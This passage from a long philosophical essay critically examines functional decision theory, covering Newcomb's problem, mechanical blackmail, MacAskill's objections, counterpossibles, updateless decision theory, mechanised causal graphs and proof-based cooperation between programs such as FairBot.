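The first figure is higher whatever q is, so she leaves the $1,000. Her calculation gives weight to scenarios in which the large box is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

### How much depends on one arrow

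EDT's calculation is the same for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, as the first section showed, and a causal theorist can also use one graph for both. FDT needs a different graph for each. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision function to the prediction, but in the lesion case no arrow runs from her function to the cancer. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking only because of this difference, which the theorist must supply.

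Once someone has drawn the graph, FDT is as exact as its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once she has started it. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay. The program then sends the agent a letter.

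CDT and EDT recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. FDT's advice depends on e, the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse.

1. If F(letter) is "pay", the agent always receives the letter and loses $1,000.
2. If F(letter) is "refuse", she receives the letter only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, so she loses e × $1,000,000 on average.
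3. Refusing is better when 1,000,000e is less than 1,000, which means when e is below 0.001, or 0.1%.

At Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. They also write that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100. The threshold barely changes if the blackmailer also wrongly spares people who would pay, at the same error rate e. Paying then costs $1,000(1 − e) on average, and the two acts are equally good when e is 1/1,001.

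Suppose the rate is 0.09% and the letter arrives. The agent knows that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes, but still refuses and loses the million. This verdict is precise, though many people will find it hard to accept.

The exactness depends on the arrow from F(letter) to the blackmailer's prediction. Suppose we remove it, so that the agent receives the letter with some probability b whatever her function yields. Paying then costs 1,000b on average and refusing costs 1,000,000b, so the same formula recommends paying. To work out what FDT recommends in a new case, we must first know whether to draw the arrow.

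### "Technical rather than philosophical"

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's formula "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's. Pearl explained how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that his methods can be extended to other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They say that working out these other dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

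They nevertheless describe the difficulty with counterpossibles as "technical rather than philosophical". They base this partly on mathematicians' ease with open conjectures, mentioned earlier. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output. People seem to handle such questions fairly well, since they often notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account.

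An FDT agent often knows that she is supposing something impossible, which weakens the comparison with mathematicians. Someone who explores what would follow if an open conjecture were false doesn't know this about her own supposition. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who understands the theory should be almost certain that her function yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and she must still evaluate the scenario in which it yields two-boxing. People's skill with ordinary predictors doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who thinks "she knows me well, so she will have guessed that I'd do this" may be relying only on a correlation.

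FDT's claim to elegance also needs qualifying. Its formula is no longer than CDT's and has none of the benchmarks or cycle-breaking procedures that other philosophers have added, but it requires a graph that contains everything in a causal graph plus further dependencies. Nobody yet knows how to supply that graph, so FDT's complications are harder to inspect than those of Wedgwood and Gallow, who wrote theirs into the rule.

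### Predictors who do not run the algorithm

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill argues that FDT does not give its supporters the answer they want in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor only has to do slightly better than chance, and there are many ways to do that without modelling anyone's reasoning. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know what the agent did in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these correlations like the one between smoking and cancer, and recommends two-boxing.

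A defender of FDT could insist that such predictions do depend subjunctively on the agent's decision. MacAskill replies that without an account of dependence we cannot tell whether they do, and that FDT is therefore less a new theory than "a promissory note". A defender could instead accept two-boxing in these cases, as Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, suggests in his comments on the critique. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason to want FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

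The nationality example is weak because an Englishwoman who knows that the predictor always leaves English people's boxes empty will take both boxes on any of the three theories. The objection is stronger if the predictor uses something the agent cannot observe, such as a gene that inclines people to one-box. Most people who one-box then leave with a million, just as they do when the predictor runs a simulation. FDT's supporters have to say that these people are rich because of their genes and that nobody should imitate them, which is very close to what two-boxers say about all one-boxers.

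The blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the case against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), and added that the problem also arises with predictors who do model the agent. Such a predictor will rarely run exactly the same algorithm as the agent. If the agent's function and the predictor's slightly different function both yield one-boxing, each result is mathematically necessary. The question is then whether the predictor's function would also have yielded two-boxing if the agent's had. Yudkowsky and Soares's model assigns a 99% probability to this, but that figure describes how often predictions match the choices people actually make, not what would follow from a choice the agent's function could not have yielded.

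Bentham's Bulldog explains why the agent can't answer this by asking what she would expect if she learned that her function yields two-boxing. If she learned that it yields one-boxing, she would think it likely that she had the one-boxing gene, so she would one-box against the gene-reading predictor too. By the same reasoning, she would refrain from smoking in the lesion case. FDT would then be a form of EDT and give the verdict that FDT's supporters hold against EDT.

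The same problem can arise even if she uses this evidence only to draw conclusions about other algorithms, which rules out conclusions about the lesion. Imagine an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and, when it finds one, both damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Her decision to refrain would be evidence about that algorithm's output, and FDT would again recommend refraining. FDT therefore needs a relation between algorithms that is stronger than a correlation between their outputs but doesn't require the algorithms to be identical.

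### A sudden change of verdict

MacAskill next objects to FDT with a series of cases. In the first, a physical condition, S, inclines people to one-box and also, through some mindless process, puts money in their opaque boxes. Nothing in this process models the agent's reasoning, so FDT recommends two-boxing. In the last, a person looks for S, works out that anyone who has it will one-box, and for that reason fills the opaque boxes of people with S. Because this person is making a prediction, FDT's supporters will presumably want to one-box. In the cases between, creatures respond to S but only half understand what they are doing. FDT's verdict must switch somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

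Several commenters on the critique replied that sudden switches are common. Someone who always takes the cheaper of two hotels will switch abruptly as one of them raises its price a cent at a time. But the hotels cost almost the same when she switches, so it hardly matters which she picks. The choice does matter where FDT switches. If the correlation is 99% throughout the series, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on one side of the line, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 on the other.

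A better reply is that the agent should be unsure which side of the line she is on. Let c be her probability that the contents of the box depend on her decision function. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by 979,000c − 1,000(1 − c), so she would one-box whenever c was above 1/980, or about 0.1%. If c rises gradually through the series, so does the value of one-boxing, and the verdict changes where the two acts are equally good.

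Demski similarly argues that CDT's advice can also change when a small physical difference changes what causes what. MacAskill's last objection to the definition is that there is no fact for the agent to be unsure about, in which case neither reply helps.

### Two calculators

He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then displays the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people in the foreign land write negative numbers without a sign and positive numbers with one, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

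MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its outputs. If so, it is also a matter of interpretation whether a predictor who simulates the agent is running the agent's algorithm. FDT would recommend one-boxing under one reading of the simulation's outputs and two-boxing under another, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either reading.

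*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent relabelling turns one's outputs into the other's, and that FDT requires no more sameness than this. That seems right about the calculators, but MacAskill has a further worry about such generous standards. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to steps in a computation, and there can be many such mappings, so one process may run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an agent who imagined her function yielding a different act would also have to imagine a different economy, and the value of that change could outweigh the money in the boxes.

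Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also thinks that other tasks, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computations a physical system performs. That is a reason to hope such facts exist, but it doesn't show what they are.

FDT's supporters need a standard for when two systems run the same algorithm, and both strict and loose standards cause problems. Under a strict standard, almost no realistic predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent, so FDT recommends two-boxing in nearly every Newcomb problem. Under a loose standard, FDT treats irrelevant parts of the world as varying with the agent's choice.

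Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle in which the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her until that moment. The other player defects. If the agent also defects, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, their algorithms differ, so she should have defected. The puzzle arises only if the players' choices in the game help determine whether their algorithms are the same. A supporter of FDT can deny that they do, because two people who compute the same function on the same inputs cannot choose differently. But this reply works only if something other than those choices determines which functions the players compute, and the calculator example casts doubt on whether anything does.

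### What follows from an impossible supposition

MacAskill's calculators raise a problem about physical systems. Schwarz raises problems that would remain even if we knew exactly which function every system computed.

One difficulty is that anything follows from an impossible supposition, at least in mathematics as people normally practise it. To prove that there is no largest prime number, one supposes that there is, multiplies all the primes together and adds one. The result is not divisible by any of the primes, so it must be a new prime larger than all of them, which contradicts the supposition. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, including the contradiction. Suppose an agent reasons in this way about a function that in fact yields one-boxing. She could derive that if it yielded two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and also that the box would contain a million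 dollars. She could derive any payoff for two-boxing, so she would have no expected value to compare with that of one-boxing.

MacAskill gets a similar result by imagining the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so that world might have no atoms, in which case it would be worthless whichever boxes anyone took.

The graph prevents this collapse. When the agent sets F(x) to "both boxes", she recomputes only what the arrows lead to, not everything that follows mathematically. Schwarz's objection would therefore defeat a "true" operator that worked like a mathematical proof, but it doesn't show that FDT's formula gives no answer once we have the graph. It does mean that we can't justify the graph by saying its arrows show what follows from the supposition, because everything follows from it. Something else has to explain why an arrow runs to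 the prediction but not to the number of atoms.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's revised probabilities would be incoherent, which would keep FDT outside Joyce's theorem and threaten the idea of an expected value. Suppose the agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic but assigns zero probability to one of their consequences. A bet that pays $1 if the axioms are true seems worth $1 to her. A bet that pays $1 if the axioms and the consequence are both true seems worth nothing to her, even though it wins in exactly the same circumstances. If her valuation of an act can likewise depend on how it is described, FDT's formula may have no single answer. Demski replies that newer theories of probability don't require certainty about everything that one's beliefs entail, though he concedes that defining the right suppositions remains "a grave difficulty".

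### What stays the same

Schwarz's remaining worry is about what to hold fixed when we suppose that FDT yields a particular act for a particular problem. We understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But a claim about what FDT yields is not about any one time or place, so it is harder to say what should stay the same when we suppose it.

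Suppose that FDT yields act B in problem P and act B′ in a different problem, P′. Schwarz asks whether an agent who imagines FDT yielding A in P instead may assume that it still yields B′ in P′. Let A be $10 worse for her than B, and let A′, an alternative in P′, be $100 better than B′. If the output for P′ stays fixed, she should choose B. If it would change to A′ when the output for P changes to A, then A comes out ahead by $90, and FDT recommends an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

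Yudkowsky and Soares treat a function's outputs for different inputs as independent in one example and as linked in another. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, they change the function's output for when the large box is full, but hold fixed q, the probability of two-boxing when it is empty. In the other example, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a session at the gym at $1,000. They argue that under FDT she should go today, because today's decision is so similar to next week's that she should expect to decide the same way both times. But next week she will have different observations, so her function will have a different input, and its output will be a separate variable in her graph. She has a reason to go today only if someone has linked the two variables.

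The formula does not require linking the two visits to the gym or keeping the full and empty boxes apart, though both choices are natural. Someone who thought that an agent's tendency to leave money behind would show up with both full and empty boxes could link those outputs as well, and nothing in the definition would rule this out.

### Which gaps a definition could close

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their open problem as one about knowledge, namely how an agent can discover what depends on her decision function. She can often learn about causes by changing one thing and seeing what else changes, but she can't make a function yield a different output on the same input. Demski doubts that this is a serious handicap. He suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run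 on separate computers. But the robot would observe that their moves always match, and a gene-reading predictor's forecasts could match people's choices just as reliably. Observation can help an agent draw the graph only once someone has specified how dependence differs from reliable correlation.

Most of the critics' objections are about what dependence means. The objections about the calculators, about suppositions from which everything follows, and about what to hold fixed all raise the question of what would make one graph correct and another mistaken. If nothing would, better methods of gathering evidence won't help, and Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to call the difficulty technical. A full definition would answer these objections, but it might not answer the charge of incoherence. If it still required agents to suppose something that contradicts the arithmetic they accept, they would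 need a replacement for ordinary probability theory.

MacAskill's complaint about predictors who don't run the agent's algorithm would still apply if dependence were defined. Any definition that allows the agent to smoke in the lesion case has to distinguish dependence from correlation, and functional decision theory will then recommend two-boxing against a predictor who reads genes. The verdict would also still change suddenly if the definition made dependence all-or-nothing and the agent knew the exact threshold.

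MacAskill accepts that "with very major work" someone might develop a version of FDT that overcomes some of these problems. He would still reject it, because any version would sometimes recommend an act the agent knows is worse for her, such as taking a box she can see contains a live bomb.

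## Attempts to define dependence on an algorithm

Philosophers and computer scientists have attempted parts of this work, some before Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper. Some proposals keep the impossible supposition and try to give rules for reasoning from it. Others replace it with a supposition that could be true, or avoid supposing anything about the agent's function. Nearly all of them recommend one-boxing against a predictor who simulates the agent. They differ more on cases involving twins, genes and lesions.

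### Whichever algorithm she has

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that "my decision algorithm" can refer in two ways. It can work like "the winning number" in a lottery, which picks out different numbers in different possible worlds, or like "7", which always picks out the same one. If the winning number is 7, the winning number could have been even, but the number 7 could not. Yudkowsky and Soares treat "my decision algorithm" like "7", so their agent has to suppose something impossible. The agent could instead suppose that whichever algorithm she has picks a certain act, which could be true because she might have had a different algorithm.

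In Newcomb's problem, she supposes that her algorithm, whichever it is, picks both boxes. A predictor who reliably reads people's algorithms would have read that one, so the opaque box is probably empty. If she instead supposes that it picks one box, the opaque box is probably full. The expected values are again $11,000 for taking both boxes and $990,000 for taking one. In the smoking lesion problem, which algorithm she has makes no difference to whether she has the lesion, so she smokes. Kocurek, a causal theorist who grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of discussion, thinks this reading arguably yields them in the standard cases.

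It does not imply what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to say about their two calculators. Suppose that the function the first calculator computes, whichever it is, had returned 7337 for 6288 + 1048. That calculator would then have been computing something other than addition, and the one on the other side of the world would still have displayed 7336. Similarly, if an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin had run a different algorithm, her twin would still have run the original one, unless we also suppose that whatever made them alike had been different.

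We therefore need to know how far back the supposed difference goes. If it goes back to the twins' shared origin, the agent cooperates. But a predictor might read a gene that shapes people's algorithms. If the difference goes back to the gene, she will one-box against that predictor too, and she will give up smoking if the lesion works the same way.

Kocurek also identifies an assumption that makes the supposition impossible again, and calls it Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the agent's actual algorithm. The assumption has two parts:

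- Supposing that whichever algorithm she has picks act a, she is certain that she would still have δ.
- Supposing that δ itself picks a, she is also certain that she would still have δ.

The two readings then coincide, given a few modest principles about supposition. Few people satisfy the assumption, because few know what their algorithm is, though someone might learn it from years of therapy or invasive brain scans. Kocurek thinks the assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the agents FDT's developers first had in mind.

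An agent that knows its own code can consider choosing differently without supposing anything impossible. Someone can be certain that a light is on and still think that it would be off if nobody had flipped the switch. In the same way, a program can be certain that its code is δ and still conclude that, if its algorithm had picked both boxes, its programmers would have written different code. The supposition is impossible only if the agent holds δ fixed while supposing that δ does something it cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have such agents in mind when they ask what would happen if FDT itself recommended something else.

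### Putting impossible suppositions in order

For those agents, Kocurek turns to existing theories of counterpossibles. On the usual account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" clause holds in the most similar worlds where its "if" clause is true. One group of theories extends this account by adding impossible worlds. To apply these theories to Newcomb's problem, we would have to say which of two impossible worlds is more like ours. In one, the agent's function and the predictor's model both yield "both boxes", and the opaque box is empty. In the other, the function yields "both boxes" but the model still yields "one box", and the opaque box is full. If similarity to the actual past matters most, the second world is closer, and FDT recommends two-boxing.

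Another group of theories adds mathematical facts to causal graphs, with arrows to whatever holds because of them. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares do, and it leaves open which arrows to draw. Kocurek doubts that any single graph or ordering of worlds works in every case. He suggests tailoring graphs and orderings to particular applications, or training artificial agents to find the ones that yield the most utility. But evidential and causal theorists already disagree about whether the wealth of one-boxers counts in favour of one-boxing, and they could disagree in the same way about whether the utility a graph yields counts in its favour.

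Kocurek has a more specific answer to Schwarz's charge of incoherence. Someone who supposes that it is both raining and not raining seems to give a probability of 1 to both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes this person's language from the language a theorist uses to state the laws of probability. Under the supposition, the person's "not" can mean something different from the theorist's "not", so both sentences can be true. The theorist's negation of "it is raining" still has a probability of 0, so the laws hold.

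An agent using this method works out what would follow from a false sum by finding an interpretation of the words that makes the sum true, then asking what else would be true. But many interpretations would make it true. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand the claim that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The plus sign might stand for a different operation, such as subtraction, or for one that matches addition except on these two numbers. "1048" might name another number, or people might write whatever comes after an equals sign in base 16. If no word has changed its meaning, we can subtract the same numbers from both sides until we conclude that 0 is not equal to 0.

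A change of notation would not empty the opaque box. To model the box as empty, the agent must combine her new interpretation with a world in which the predictor acted differently, and the method does not require her to choose that world. Kocurek grants that the range of reasonable interpretations depends on context, and that in this sense the problem "lingers". His proposal makes FDT's probabilities coherent but does not determine what they should be.

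*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the fact that anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then anyone who supposes that it recommends two-boxing can prove everything, including that 0 = 1. We could throw out every supposed world "contaminated" by such a proof, and the act in the remaining world would be FDT's recommendation. The essay presents this as speculation that probably won't work. One reason for doubt is that the test can't guide a choice, because whichever act an agent's function picks, the world with that act is the only uncontaminated one.

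### Matching one process to another

Pragmatic FDT, from the 2026 reply to MacAskill about the two calculators, drops counterpossibles. Two processes match if, like the calculators, they behave alike once we relabel the inputs and outputs of one of them. This doesn't depend on whether they are really running the same algorithm. The comparison can leave out irrelevant detail, such as how someone presses the keys, and it need not cover every input.

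An agent starts with CDT's recommendation for each situation. She then looks for matches between her own behaviour and other processes, and asks whether she would do better to behave differently, given that the matching process would differ too. She acts on a match only if she can build it, has good grounds to believe it, and can gain from it. If she finds none, she follows CDT. This answers MacAskill's example of the US economy, since nobody has found a usable match between an economy and a person's reasoning.

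Pragmatic FDT gives different verdicts for different predictors:

| How the predictor forecasts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Take both boxes | The agent's way of choosing does not select her nationality |
| By a gene | Take both boxes | Nobody has seen the gene vary with the decision |
| By a shrewd person's intuition | Usually take both boxes | Intuition follows her reasoning only roughly |
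| By simulating her | Take one box | Her choice matches the simulation's |
| By simulating her, when she can tell whether she is in the simulation | Take one box in the simulation and both in reality | The predictor sees only the simulated choice |

The verdict changes from two-boxing to one-boxing as the predictor improves, then back to two-boxing if the agent is clever enough to recognise a simulation. The theory's proponent accepts these switches because they happen where a usable match appears or changes.

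The verdict about intuition is awkward for FDT's supporters. Suppose the shrewd person predicts correctly 60% of the time. If her forecast depended on the agent's decision, one-boxing would have an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. Pragmatic FDT would still usually recommend taking both boxes, and implies that the predictor will foresee this. The agent then leaves with $1,000, the same outcome for which FDT's supporters criticize CDT.

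Matching captures one real difference between a simulation and a gene. A simulation takes inputs, so we can check whether it agrees with the agent on hundreds of problems, whereas a gene has nothing comparable to check. But pragmatic FDT allows a match to cover only some inputs, and a match restricted to Newcomb's problem could pair the two forms of the gene with the agent's two choices. The proposal excludes this match because we have never seen the gene change with the decision, but we have also never seen a simulation give two different answers to exactly the same input.

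The grounds for believing in a match range from formal proof, in toy models, to common sense. The proponent acknowledges that this brings human judgement into the theory, and defends judgement as a way of detecting facts. If a driver in a story can read faces, we must have had some reason to believe it, and we can give the agent that reason. This defence is reasonable for facts about how often a predictor is right. But we also have to judge whether the agent can exploit a reliable correlation, which a definition of dependence was supposed to settle. Agents who differ in their skill at finding matches may also be right to choose differently, so a description of the boxes and the predictor is not enough to determine the verdict.

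### Ranking policies by the prior

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent ranks policies instead of acts. She calculates each policy's expected utility using her prior, the probabilities she had before making her observations. She then takes the act that the highest-ranked policy prescribes for those observations, even if her new evidence makes another act look better.

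Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, treats FDT as a loose name for a family of theories and UDT as a clearer member of it. MacAskill had found "utility achieved" hopelessly vague, but in UDT it means expected utility according to the agent's prior.

MacAskill objects that this standard would make people ignore what they have learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones has tasted both and prefers hummus, but avocado still looks better by her prior. Demski answers that a policy can take the tasting into account. If she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, then always taking avocado is worth 0.7 by her prior. Taking whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1, so under UDT she takes the hummus. UDT departs from ordinary advice only in special cases, such as when someone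 has predicted her policy.

cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, made the theory exact for one class of problems. The model is a branching tree. At some points chance picks the branch, with stated probabilities, and at others the player does. Each end of the tree has a utility. Points that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and she must follow the same strategy at all of them, though she may randomise separately each time. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility from the start of the tree.

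We can fit Newcomb's problem into this model by treating the predictor's simulation as another decision point in the same information set as the real choice. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the simulated player takes one box. Let p be the probability of taking one box under the player's strategy.

1. The box is full with probability p, which is worth $1,000,000p.
2. The real player takes both boxes with probability 1 − p, which adds $1,000(1 − p).
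3. The total is $1,000 + $999,000p, so the best strategy is p = 1.

Nobody has to imagine a function giving an output it does not give, but the information set now represents the dependence that FDT represents with an arrow. If the predictor reads a gene instead, the tree has no simulated choice, and chance picks the gene at the start. The player's strategy is then the same whichever gene she has, so the tree cannot represent a correlation between the gene and her choice, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. A commenter on cousin_it's post notes that such a diagram has a definite solution, but that we still need a theory of why it "should be drawn THIS way and not THAT way".

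A causal theorist can also derive one-boxing from the same tree. If the player cannot tell whether she is real or the simulation, she may think the two equally likely. Taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is real, so CDT recommends one-boxing. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that, for agents without memory, any policy UDT ranks highest is also consistent with CDT, provided the agent uses SIA, a rule for assigning probabilities to the situations she might be in.

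The converse is false. Suppose a player reaches the same information set twice, and gets 10 for choosing A both times, 5 for choosing B both times, and nothing otherwise. If her policy is B, switching to A just once would reduce her payoff from 5 to 0, so CDT permits B, but UDT selects A.

The causal argument assumes that the simulated player cares how much money the real one gets. A player who cared only about herself and thought she might be a simulation about to end would not have this reason to take one box. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent.

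With transparent boxes, the best strategy from the start of the tree is to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Demski acknowledges that CDT follows a different standard, which requires a strategy to be best from every point the player might reach. Game theorists have defined both standards exactly, so UDT's precision gives it no advantage here. Applying UDT also requires specifying where the tree begins, whereas CDT and EDT require only the agent's present beliefs. Demski therefore says that a decision problem should always include some account of how agents come to face it, since otherwise there is no prior by which to judge their policies.

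The model also leaves out uncertainty about mathematics. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives her $10,000 if she would have paid on tails. By her prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so under UDT she pays even after seeing tails.

Replacing the coin with a distant digit of pi brings back the counterpossibles that the tree had avoided. An agent who has not calculated the digit may give each result a probability of 1/2, but one of the two branches describes a mathematical impossibility. cousin_it asks how we know that calculating the digit by another method would give the same answer in that branch "rather than blow up the calculator".

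### Separating two parts of FDT

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make graphs more explicit by adding a second layer. Above each ordinary variable is a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary one responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is a policy for that decision. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. FDT then has this form:

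Choose the rule d that maximises E(U | do(D = d))

D is the variable for her decision rule and U is the utility. She sets the whole rule rather than a single act and does not condition on what she has observed.

This definition separates two features of FDT. One is updatelessness, which FDT shares with UDT. The other is a "logical" notion of causation, on which changing the agent's rule also changes every copy of it. MacDermott and colleagues combine these features in different ways and work out what each combination recommends:

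| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT agrees with FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem while using only physical causes. In principle, an experimenter could obtain the information the theory requires by randomly assigning decision rules to people before the predictor examines them. The theory resembles Kocurek's possible supposition and has the same difficulty with twins. Suppose two machines compile the same source code. Changing the compiled code in the agent's machine doesn't change her twin, so she defects. If we instead suppose that the source code compiles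 differently everywhere, the twin changes too and the agent cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody has formalised this wider supposition well enough to explain how an agent could discover, even in principle, what would follow from it.

Updateless EDT needs no such supposition, because it uses only ordinary conditional probabilities, and it agrees with FDT in all three columns. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because agents who pay lose more on average. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that the two differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. In that problem, an updateless EDT agent refrains from smoking if a policy of smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. For the same reason, she one-boxes against a predictor who reads a gene correlated with people's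 policies.

The graphs also show why some problems have no consistent description. Suppose a predictor always forecasts correctly whether the agent will take one box, and it fills the large transparent box if she will and leaves it empty otherwise. If her rule is to take one box when the large one is empty and both when it is full, either forecast will be false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the prediction depend on her decision rule, for instance on what she would do if she saw a full box.

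Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, evaluates a theory by imagining that we enforce it across a whole population, perhaps through education, and measuring how well people do. We could really educate people this way, so the method avoids counterpossibles. By this measure, the best theory for Newcomb's problem depends on how strongly the prediction tracks the theory people follow. The method ranks theories for a population, and someone already facing the boxes may ask why that ranking should settle what she does now.

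### Programs that prove things about each other

We can define one kind of dependence exactly for computer programs. In the simplest case, a program called CliqueBot reads its opponent's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperates only if the code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, but two versions with a trivial difference in how their code is written both defect.

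Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use provability instead of identity. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S.

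1. Let S be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each then cooperates, so S is true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to prove steps 2 and 3, so by Löb's theorem they prove S.
5. The two programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The two programs may be in different programming languages and may even use different axioms. If FairBot's axioms are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. This version covers programs that search only for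 proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies of the FairBot-like program still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

These results show that one program's choice can depend on another's in a precise sense even when neither choice causes the other and the programs are not identical. But FairBot is a rule for one game and does not compare the utilities of its options. Barasz and colleagues tried to define what would make such a program the best and found several obstacles. One is that for any two programs of the type they study, if the two behave differently, some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so neither does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

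*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a more general, proof-based form of UDT that does compare options. The agent looks for proofs of what each policy would earn and picks the policy with the best result. It does not need to be told which parts of the world are copies of it. If a predictor runs the agent's code, the agent can work out that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000.

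This approach has a version of the problem that anything follows from an impossible supposition. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a program that can take $5 or $10 and might take the $5. If it found a proof that taking the $5 would earn it $5 and taking the $10 would earn it nothing, it would take the $5. The claim about the $10 would then be true, because in ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. Since the claim is true if it is provable, it is provable by Löb's theorem, and the program takes the $5 if it finds this proof before any better one. The remedy is to add a clause that makes the program act contrary to any proof about which act it will take. Like clauses that others have added to EDT and CDT, it is there to stop one unwanted verdict.

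Demski cites modal UDT, a related theory that uses the logic of provability, as evidence that FDT's suppositions can be made exact. In modal UDT, the agent is a program that takes only one act, but the other acts count as possible if the program cannot prove that it will not take them. Demski also notes that formal theories of this kind give an unwelcome verdict in Agent Simulates Predictor, a case in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor will do.

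Commenters on cousin_it's post discuss a version in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a short proof that the agent will take one box. The agent proves that two-boxing earns $1,000 and that one-boxing earns nothing, though the latter is true only because the agent will not one-box. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even though the predictor was right. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that would do well against accurate predictors, but this exact version of that theory does badly because the agent is cleverer than the predictor.

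### Which verdict to give up

No current proposal is precise and simple and also gives all the verdicts that first made FDT attractive. Updateless EDT comes closest to being precise and simple, and its most obvious drawback is its verdict in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept this drawback, since they have told philosophers to stop using that example. They would then lose the case they used to show that FDT improves on EDT, though XOR blackmail would still distinguish updateless EDT from ordinary EDT.

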